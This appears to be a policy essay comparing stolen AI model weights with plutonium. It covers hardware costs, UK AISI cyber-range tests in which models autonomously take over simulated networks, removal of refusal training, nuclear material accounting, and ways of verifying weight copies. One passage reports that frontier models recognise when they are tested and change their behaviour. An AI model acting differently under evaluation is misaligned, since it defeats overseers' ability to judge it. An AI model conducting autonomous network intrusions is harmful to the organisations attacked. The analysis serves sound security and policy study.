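The holder of a weights file needs accelerators with enough memory, software, electricity and some technical skill. Memory is usually the hardest requirement to meet. A model of 1.05 trillion parameters, the size of Mistral Large 4, takes up about 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU that came onto the market in 2024, has 141 gigabytes of memory:

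- 7 × 141 = 987 gigabytes, which is too little;
- 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 gigabytes to spare.

The program running the model uses the spare memory to store intermediate results for each text it is processing, which it would otherwise have to recompute for every new token. Longer texts take up more memory, so eight accelerators can run the model, but not on many long texts at once.

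Manufacturers sell servers with eight such accelerators as a standard product. In 2025 one server cost very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, while cloud companies rented out the accelerators for a few dollars each per hour. At $3 an hour each, eight would cost about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A server draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric kettles. Larger models need more servers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). At 8 bits per parameter, it would need at least 20 H200s, which in practice means three servers.

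A competent systems administrator could set up the software without an AI researcher. A holder who had prepared as thoroughly as the IAEA's hypothetical state would already have the server running and tested with another model. Loading the weights from fast drives at 5 gigabytes a second would then take about three and a half minutes. Copying them to the server over an ordinary one-gigabit-a-second connection would take a little over two hours. A holder who had not prepared might need a day or more to rent and configure a server, which is still much less time than it takes to build a plant for working plutonium.

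Someone with the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and this is often easy, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

Running thousands of copies takes far more hardware than running one. If every copy had its own eight-accelerator server, 1,000 copies would need 8,000 accelerators, twice the number of chips that Mistral used to train Large 4 (though Mistral's were newer). At $3 per accelerator-hour, they would cost $24,000 an hour, or about $210 million a year. This overstates the cost of 1,000 simultaneous tasks, because one set of weights in memory can serve several tasks at once. Even so, a holder who wants to work at very large scale needs a data centre, or a cloud company willing to rent one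 out. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much someone does with stolen or published weights, even when they cannot stop that person from running one copy.

For many purposes one copy would be enough. AISI estimated the cost of a long simulated cyberattack in which a model processes 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Those prices are for renting a share of someone else's hardware, so a person with a private server would have different costs. Even so, an ordinary criminal could easily afford the computing power for a single attempt.

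### Cyberattacks, where the output can be the act

A language model produces only text, but a short program can pass that text to a computer as commands and return the results to the model. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. A model used this way can carry out an attack as well as explain one.

AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens in a run.

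No model had completed the range before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published figures for Kimi K3 and the leading American models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The results so far are:

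| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

All of these models except Kimi K3 are closed-weight. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the model's weights after the test. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore now run a model that has completed the whole attack. One success in ten is not reliable, but an attacker with many possible targets can tolerate frequent failures.

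The range is easier to attack than most real networks. It has no defenders or defensive tools, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model, and the designers built in a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own if someone first gives it access and directs it to attack.

AISI has since tested models on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger protection and no deliberate route through it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the model must take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research network, starting without a password for any of them. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve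 hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with one more cut short by an infrastructure fault, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

According to Help Net Security, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run. The range took five months to design, build and secure.

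Both models formed hypotheses about the protected services, devised experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This behaviour matters for the comparison with plutonium because it reduces the expertise the holder has to supply. The models had to work out the sequence of weaknesses themselves on Zero Energy, whereas a human expert had at least arranged it for them on The Last Ones.

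But several things made the test easier than AISI had intended or than a real attack would be. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than they should have had. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was also small and kept everything on its own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones.

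AISI had also disabled the models' guardrails, so the results are a poor guide to what a paying customer could do with GPT-6 Astra. They are a better guide to what a thief could do with its weights, since a thief would not have to keep the guardrails. The thief would still have to get into the target network and avoid or outpace its defenders.

Like grades of plutonium, the Astra models and Kimi K3 differ in how much work they leave to their holder. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. A plutonium holder cannot easily change the isotopes, but the holder of a model can give it better tools or a larger budget. AISI expects that both would improve results on its ranges.

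### Biology, where laboratory work remains

A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone has to do the delicate work by hand, and a beginner can fail even with correct instructions. Frontier models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those tests do not measure whether a beginner would ask the model the right questions or be able to apply its answers.

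Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only ordinary internet resources. Both groups attempted tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results. Earlier studies of this kind had involved ten or fewer people or covered only a short period.

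Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people worse at the work, but there was also no evidence that they turned beginners into competent virologists.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and an improvement of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. The results for individual tasks were more favourable to AI, with the group using models having a higher success rate in four of the five. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty was wide and included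 the possibility of no benefit.

The trial also tested only novices, and only models from mid-2025. Trained biologists might gain more from a model because they could recognise a useful answer and carry it out, or less because they already knew most of what it told them. The models in the trial were more than a year old when AISI tested the Astra models. Newer ones may be better at guiding someone through practical work, but better scores on written tests would not be enough to show that. The trial is therefore good evidence that the need for laboratory skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in 2025, but only weak evidence of how long it will remain one.

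### Harms for which the claim holds

A complete weights file needs no further manufacture before it works as a model. That leaves its holder with almost nothing to do before causing harm, but mainly when a computer can carry out the harmful act. The clearest case is an attack on a poorly defended network. The holder needs a server, a program that passes on commands and a way into the network, and the most capable models can often do the rest. For this purpose, weights are closer to a finished product than plutonium metal is, since even a fully prepared state needs a week or more to shape the metal and must then assemble the weapon.

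It is less certain that models can successfully attack well-defended organisations. Zero Energy shows that models can do much of the technical work, but not that they can get in from outside or avoid being noticed by a security team. An attacker can sometimes cause physical damage through machinery that already exists. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, although that range also lacked active defenders.

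The claim does not hold for biological weapons on the evidence from 2025. For these weapons, model weights are more like an expert adviser than like separated plutonium, and controls on materials and laboratories can still stop someone who has a working model. The same is true of other weapons that someone has to build, including nuclear weapons.

This difference affects how useful it is to discover a theft. If inspectors learn within days that plutonium is missing, a government may still have time to find it before anyone makes a weapon. Someone who steals weights to attack computer networks could begin the same day. Developers therefore have to rely much more on preventing theft, and potential victims have to rely much more on defending their networks before a theft happens.

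## Counting a material and counting copies of a file

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium because taking it from one place leaves less of it there. Chemical processing neither creates nor destroys plutonium, and the small amount that decays is predictable. If a plant's stock has fallen by more than recorded shipments and predicted decay explain, either the figures are wrong or some of the plutonium is somewhere it should not be. Copying a weights file does not reduce the developer's stock, so checking that stock would not reveal the copy.

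### The material balance

Accounting for plutonium is much like stocktaking in a shop. The operator divides a plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The gap between the stock according to the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

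If a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should then hold 550 kg. If the operator measures 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. IAEA inspectors examine the records and repeat some of the measurements, because a state that wanted to divert plutonium could have the operator falsify either.

The result means different things at different sites. In a store where the plutonium stays in closed cans, the IAEA expects the gap to be exactly zero, and any other figure indicates a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Inspectors do not have to check every can. Their basic formula for the size of a sample is:

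*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of cans, *D* is the number that a thief would have to empty to get the amount in question, and *β* is the acceptable probability of missing all the emptied cans. In a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors would have to check 438 cans for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four. A thief who took a little from each of many cans would leave more of them short, but inspectors would need finer measurements to notice.

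The gap is almost never zero at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid and then becomes powder. Every measurement of volume, weight or concentration has some error. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment, which the industry calls hold-up, and some goes out with the waste, where it is difficult to measure. The gap can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether such errors could explain the gap. Even if they could, a thief could have taken some of the plutonium without falsifying any records. The IAEA calls this method of concealment "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

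### What an annual balance can miss

Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its material balance once a year. If the standard error of the balance is 1 per cent of the plutonium processed, that is 80 kg. Even if nobody took anything, the material unaccounted for would be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they set the limit at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg, a plant with no losses will set off a false alarm in 5 per cent of years. But a real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

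(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

With the factor rounded to 3.3, the figure is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, is a tenth of a standard error. It would set off the alarm with a probability of about 6 per cent, barely above the 5 per cent probability of an alarm when nothing is missing.

The 1 per cent is the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. The IAEA lists 0.5 per cent for plants that make plutonium fuel and 25 per cent for separate waste stores. These values date from the 1970s and describe what the IAEA considers achievable in normal operation, so a very well-run plant might do better. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) notes that the figure for reprocessing was the same in 1990 and 2001, and reports no progress in reducing it. *Adequacy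 of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) puts the discrepancies at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput. Even with a standard error of 0.5 per cent, the threshold in the example would be 132 kg, or more than 16 significant quantities.

The factor of 3.29 depends on the risk of error that inspectors accept. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, derives it from a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, in line with guidelines that the IAEA's outside advisers set in the 1970s. The current IAEA glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm rate. With the chance of detection still at 95 per cent, that rate would raise the factor to about 4 and the threshold to nearly 320 kg.

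Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and got 246 kg. Lyman's paper and the one by Kuperman and colleagues both repeat his figure, so they do not provide independent estimates. According to Lyman, large plants could not meet the goal of 8 kg, so the IAEA once used this kind of calculation to set an official goal that they could meet, but it had apparently dropped that goal by 1991.

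More sensitive alarms would not solve the problem. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from this annual balance alone, inspectors would have to raise the alarm in about 94 per cent of years when nothing was missing. Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms interrupt a plant's work and can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. Lyman thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 made more false alarms acceptable, as they did at airports. That might justify a modest change in the alarm limit, but only smaller measurement errors or additional methods could bring the threshold close to 8 kg.

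### Shorter balances, seals and cameras

An annual balance is only one of the methods that inspectors can use. They can also close the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. If the error stays at 1 per cent of throughput, the example plant's threshold falls in proportion:

| Balance period | Plutonium separated | Standard error | Detection threshold | Significant quantities |
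|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.8 |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.1 kg | 0.6 |

Miller likewise concluded that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant, including cleaning and measurement, takes about a week. Operators therefore use near-real-time accountancy, in which they measure the plutonium inside the equipment while the plant is running and estimate what they cannot measure.

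The table also leaves out an error that does not shrink with the balance period. Each balance includes the stock inside the equipment at the start and at the end. Suppose this stock is 400 kg and the operator can measure it to within 1 per cent, or 4 kg. The combined standard error of a weekly balance is then:

√(1.5² + 4² + 4²) ≈ 5.9 kg

The weekly threshold rises to about 19 kg, more than two significant quantities. That is still far below 264 kg, but the benefit of frequent balances depends heavily on how well operators can measure plutonium in a working plant.

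Weekly balances are also better at catching a single large theft than many small ones. Someone who took 160 grams a week would have more than 8 kg after a year without causing a noticeable gap in any week. Inspectors can add up the weekly gaps, but this helps only if the measurement errors vary randomly and partly cancel out. With purely random errors, the threshold for a year's total in the example would be about 37 kg. If the same faulty calibration affected every measurement, the errors would add up, and the threshold would again be 264 kg.

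Seals and cameras work without precise measurements of the plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues describe seals that show whether anyone has opened a tank of plutonium solution, and cameras over the pools where spent fuel is stored before reprocessing. These help even when the state is stealing the plutonium with its guards' cooperation. But they cannot cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and pumps, so Kuperman and colleagues consider them a useful addition to accounting, but not a substitute for it. They also propose designing new plants to make inspection easier, though companies are reluctant to show inspectors commercially sensitive designs.

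The 264 kg therefore measures how little assurance an annual balance gives by itself, not how much somebody could carry off in practice without being caught. Cochran is more pessimistic about the overall system and thinks that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection. He bases this on the usual size of the accounting discrepancies and does not estimate how much seals and cameras would reduce the risk.

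### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

A plant at Tokai in Japan shows how long it can take to explain a discrepancy. The plant opened in 1988 and mixed plutonium with uranium to make reactor fuel. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed unusually large amounts of powder sticking to the equipment. PNC worked with experts from Los Alamos to build a system that measured the plutonium inside the glove boxes without opening them. Lyman reports that by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg, or more than eight significant quantities.

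The new system had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, the measurements could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and recover the plutonium, but PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut down the plant, removed and cleaned the old glove boxes and installed new ones, for $100 million. In November 1996 it announced it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which may still have been more than one significant quantity.

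In January 2003, Japan admitted that the separate reprocessing plant in Tokai had measured a cumulative 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming fuel was supposed to contain. The shortfall was nearly 3 per cent of the plutonium estimated to have passed through the plant since 1977. A few months later, Japan explained all but 59 kg of it: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is difficult to measure.

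An audit published in February 2005 showed a gap of 29.6 kg in the plutonium accounts at Sellafield in the United Kingdom. BNFL, which ran the site, said the figure did not mean that any plutonium had left its plants. Three months later the public learned of a much larger accounting failure at Sellafield's Thorp reprocessing plant, where a pipe had been leaking for months. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or about 24 significant quantities, had escaped from the pipe inside the plant.

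Several safety instruments at Thorp were not working properly, and the accounting staff were the first to notice a problem, but only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. BNFL and Euratom officials had written in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at the plant. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was meant to provide overall balances and could not track material that quickly. Critics of the IAEA system are therefore right to ask how a plant's new accounting methods perform in daily use before relying on them.

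Nobody has shown that theft caused any of these discrepancies. The Tokai fuel plant and Thorp show why accounting is worthwhile despite its errors. Because matter is conserved, plutonium missing from the measured stock had to be somewhere, and people could look for it in glove boxes or under a broken pipe.

### A theft that leaves no gap

The balance for a weights file is much simpler. Suppose a developer stores one copy of a model, receives none and ships none. A thief copies the file over the network, and at the end of the year the developer checks its stock:

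copies unaccounted for = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Stealing model weights by copying them doesn't change the number of copies the developer holds, so the developer's count is the same as it would have been without the theft. This count has no measurement error, because a digital file can be compared with the original bit by bit. Better measurement can reduce the amount of plutonium that an inspector might overlook, but it cannot help detect the copying of weights.

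Copying is also quick. The time needed to send a file of 1.05 terabytes, the size of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per parameter, over a connection of 1 gigabit a second follows from its size in bits:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 = 8.4 × 10¹² bits

8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours

Transferring the file at 10 gigabits a second would take 14 minutes. The official 4-bit version would take less than an hour and a half even over the slower connection. These are minimum times, and a developer can lengthen them by capping how much data may leave its computers. A thief with access to the drives could also copy the file to a portable drive and carry it out.

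Each copy of a model's weights can be copied in turn. If everyone with the file gave a copy to one more person every 2.3 hours, a single copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or 23 hours. Doubling a stock of plutonium requires more spent fuel and a plant to reprocess it.

### Why no amount corresponds to 8 kg

The significant quantity is based on the idea that amounts matter. For the purposes of inspection, less than 8 kg of plutonium is not quite enough for a weapon, and 80 kg might be enough for ten. With weights, the first complete copy gives its holder the model, and further copies add almost nothing because the holder could make them in an afternoon. Having 10,000 copies does not make a developer more dangerous than having one. The number of copies that can run at the same time does matter, but that depends on hardware.

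Part of a model file is somewhat like an amount of plutonium below 8 kg, because it may be too little to use. A thief who had only half of a model's layers could not run it normally, and an interrupted transfer may well be useless. But no single file size marks a usable copy, because the size varies with compression. Unsloth's smallest edition of Mistral Large 4, for example, is less than a quarter of the size of the 8-bit version. A rule based on gigabytes would also treat a weak model as more dangerous than a strong one if the weak model's file were larger.

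A threshold for weights therefore has to be based on what the model can do. Regulators would have to decide which models need protection, then treat every complete copy of one as meeting the threshold. They would end up with a list of models rather than a total quantity.

Lawmakers have used the amount of computation in a model's training as a regulatory threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This number is the same whether one copy of the model exists or a million. It is also only a rough guide to ability, since brief further training can raise a model's scores considerably, as it did for Mistral Large 4.

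Testing the model directly is more relevant, but it is harder than weighing plutonium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this is a problem for proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material. Tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

In AISI's cyber tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete a simulated attack in ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. More attempts would narrow the range, but only for the network, tools and budget tested, and someone else might find tools that work better. By contrast, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which was enough to show that it could complete the attack.

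A model might also perform below its ability in a test. Rost reports that frontier models have recognised when they were being tested with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and that they change their behaviour when they do. Plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present. Rost also argues that inspectors need to be as capable as what they inspect to assess its abilities, but not to measure material. This seems too strong for tasks with a clear result, since a program can check whether a model has taken over a network. It is more plausible for tasks such as judging a new biological design, where only an expert could tell whether the answer would work.

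### What an inventory of weights could verify

If a government required developers to declare every copy of their most capable models, inspectors could check much of the declaration. They could confirm that a file is the declared one by computing its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. At a reading speed of 1 gigabyte a second, hashing 1.05 terabytes would take about 18 minutes. Inspectors would need to keep only the string, so they could check the model later without holding a copy that someone might steal.

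An intact seal on a can of plutonium is evidence that the plutonium is still inside, and therefore that nobody else has it. A matching hash is evidence that a file has not changed, but not that nobody has copied it. Hashes are also useless for finding disguised copies, because a thief can change the hash by rounding the weights, training the model a little further or encrypting the file, and the model may work just as well. The 8-bit and 4-bit editions of Mistral Large 4, for example, have different hashes.

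Access logs can record which accounts and machines read the file, when they read it and how much they read. Inspectors could compare these reads with the work approved for that day, and an unexplained read of the whole file would be good reason to investigate. To make tampering harder, each entry could be sent immediately to a separate organisation that the developer's administrators cannot control. Logs are the closest equivalent for weights to a material balance for plutonium, because they record copying, which leaves the original file unchanged.

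Ordinary use, however, produces many legitimate reads. If 1,000 servers each loaded a 1.05-terabyte model once a day, more than 1,000 terabytes of weights would cross the developer's internal network daily, and one extra copy would be only 0.1 per cent of the traffic. By coincidence, 8 kg is also 0.1 per cent of the example plant's annual output. Logs can identify individual reads, so they may reveal an extra copy that would be hard to notice in the total, but only if the copying passes through the logged software. They could miss an intruder who reads the weights directly from a server's memory or an employee who removes a backup drive.

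Inspectors could also check the number of authorised copies. The developer would keep a register of stored copies, backups and running servers, and inspectors would visit some of the listed locations without warning. They might find a copy that isn't on the register, or a server where someone had installed the model without permission. The register would need constant updating because a server makes a new copy in memory whenever it starts the model and loses that copy when it shuts down. A separate count of the copies on drives, which remain when the power is off, would be more stable and probably more useful.

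The accelerators that run the copies are the only part of the system for which a balance works as it does for plutonium in cans, because they are physical objects with serial numbers. If a data centre received 8,000 accelerators and 7,992 are there, eight are missing, and inspectors do not have to allow for measurement error. Inspectors could use the same sampling formula as for cans. The eight missing accelerators would be enough to run one copy of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits.

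Counting chips does not show what they are running. Eight accelerators in a declared data centre could be running a stolen model while inspectors count them as present. To rule this out, inspectors would need a trustworthy way to record the work on each chip, such as the one Gomes wants manufacturers to build in. Many suitable chips also exist outside any inspection system. A count of accelerators can therefore put an upper limit on the number of copies running in declared data centres, but it does not show how many copies are stored on drives elsewhere.

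### Undeclared copies and undeclared plutonium

These checks can confirm that the declared copies are where they should be, that nobody has altered them and that the declared machines are running them as agreed. They cannot rule out other copies, because the hash, the register and the chip count would all be the same if an undeclared copy were on a drive in another country. A log with no suspicious entries is somewhat better evidence, but it would have to cover every machine that had ever held the weights, without gaps.

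Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. Material balances test correctness by checking the plutonium a state has declared, but they cannot detect undeclared plutonium from a secret reactor and reprocessing plant. After discovering undeclared material and activities in some states in the early 1990s, the IAEA started a programme to improve its checks on completeness. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and give inspectors wider access.

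For states with such an agreement, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It does so after evaluating all the information it has and finding no indication of diversion or undeclared activity, so the conclusion could be wrong. Lyman reports that even the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the agency would find every undeclared activity. Kuperman and colleagues object to reducing inspections at declared plants on the basis of this conclusion.

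The absence of warning signs is stronger evidence against a hidden stock of plutonium than against hidden copies of weights. A state that makes plutonium in secret needs a reactor, fuel and a reprocessing plant. It may buy unusual equipment, build structures that satellites can photograph and release traces that inspectors can detect in air or dust samples. Such signs are easy to miss, but a thorough search that finds none makes a secret programme less likely. Inspectors can also estimate how much plutonium a known reactor could have produced and compare this with the declared amount.

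A copied weights file needs no such industry and can sit unused on a drive that gives off nothing distinctive. Past activity doesn't limit the number of copies, since one copy is enough to make all the others. A search for copies would have to cover every place where someone could keep a few small drives. It is equally hard to check a former holder's claim to have deleted its copy. Running the model may be detectable, particularly on a large scale, because thousands of accelerators need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. One server in an ordinary office would be much harder to find.

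An inventory is still useful to a developer before a theft, because each stored copy of the model is one more that someone could steal. A developer that finds 40 copies on its drives can consider whether it needs more than three.

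## How long the danger lasts, and whether the stock can be destroyed

An undeclared can of plutonium or an unregistered copy of a model would matter less if it became harmless after a few years. Plutonium decays so slowly that the decay gives almost no protection, and the numbers in a weights file stay the same for as long as someone can read them. Time still affects models more than plutonium, because newer models overtake them.

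### How slowly plutonium decays

The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of its atoms decay. For plutonium-239 it is about 24,100 years. The mass left after *t* years is:

remaining mass = starting mass × 2^(−*t* / half-life)

In fifty years, 8 kg of pure plutonium-239 loses about 11.5 g, which decays into uranium-235, also usable in weapons. About 7.8 kg of plutonium would remain after 1,000 years. It would take 24,100 years to fall to 4 kg, the threshold the US Department of Energy uses.

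Real plutonium is a mixture, and plutonium-241 decays much faster than the rest. Half of it turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Its share depends on the reactor and on how long the fuel stayed inside. The Australian Safeguards Office gives typical shares from 3.5 per cent for gas-cooled reactors to 12.8 per cent for pressurised-water reactors. The table applies the formula to 8 kg of plutonium from a pressurised-water reactor, on the assumption that the small part missing from the Australian figures is plutonium-238:

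| Isotope | Half-life (years) | At the start (kg) | After 50 years (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 88 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 | 1.93 | 1.92 |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| Plutonium-242 | 375,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All plutonium | | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The stock loses a kilogram of plutonium and gains almost 0.9 kg of americium. The americium gives off about 100 watts of heat, as well as gamma rays that pass through the gloves and thin walls of a glove box. Workers need more shielding, and fuel factories have to refuse older powder or pay to have the americium removed. The powder also becomes poorer fuel, because plutonium-241 is one of the isotopes that split most readily in a reactor.

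None of this would justify removing the guards. Americium is a different element, so a chemist can separate it from the plutonium, and the remaining 7 kg is still well above 4 kg. Weapon-grade plutonium contains very little plutonium-241, so it changes even less.

Weights never decay, but a hard drive holding them may fail within ten years, and a solid-state drive without power can lose data sooner. To keep a model, its owner has to copy it to new drives from time to time, which takes a few hours, and can use a hash to confirm that the copy is perfect. Plutonium stores need upkeep too. The British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Plutonium Disposition Strategy* (2025) mentions new facilities at Sellafield for repacking plutonium and placing it in modern stores.

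If both stocks were forgotten, the plutonium would far outlast the weights, because a drive holding them would probably be unreadable within decades. But anyone planning a treaty or a security budget has to treat either stock as permanent for as long as somebody wants to keep it.

### Relative advantage and absolute capability

When better models appear, a model loses its relative advantage but keeps its absolute capability (the tasks it can complete with a given set of tools). The version of Claude Mythos Preview that took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts would do about as well on that network in 2036, even if every other model could by then succeed in all ten.

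A stolen model can lose its advantage over freely available models within a few years, even though it still writes and programs as well as it did on the first day. OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141. A thief who had taken GPT-4 at its release could therefore have downloaded a better model for free less than two and a half years later.

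Newer plutonium does not surpass older plutonium in the same way, so a state that separated its plutonium in the 1960s is hardly worse off than one that did so last year.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asks whether stolen weights are worth less because the next generation will soon surpass them. Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, replies that this depends on what the thief wants. The newer generation matters in a competition between countries over who has the most capable models, though he thinks a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less if the fear is misuse, because someone who can use a model to do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

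His second argument holds as long as the terrible thing remains possible, which depends on the target as well as the model. His estimate of years looks too high for 2026. He cites the training costs of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which newer models surpassed long ago. A country without a frontier developer can now download models only months behind the best.

### How far open-weight models lag

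Once an open-weight model matches a stolen one, anyone can download equivalent capabilities. The lag between the best closed-weight and open-weight models therefore roughly measures how long a thief has capabilities that the public lacks.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed-weight frontier by an average of four months. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at around three months. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure is approximate because individual scores are uncertain by several points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159.

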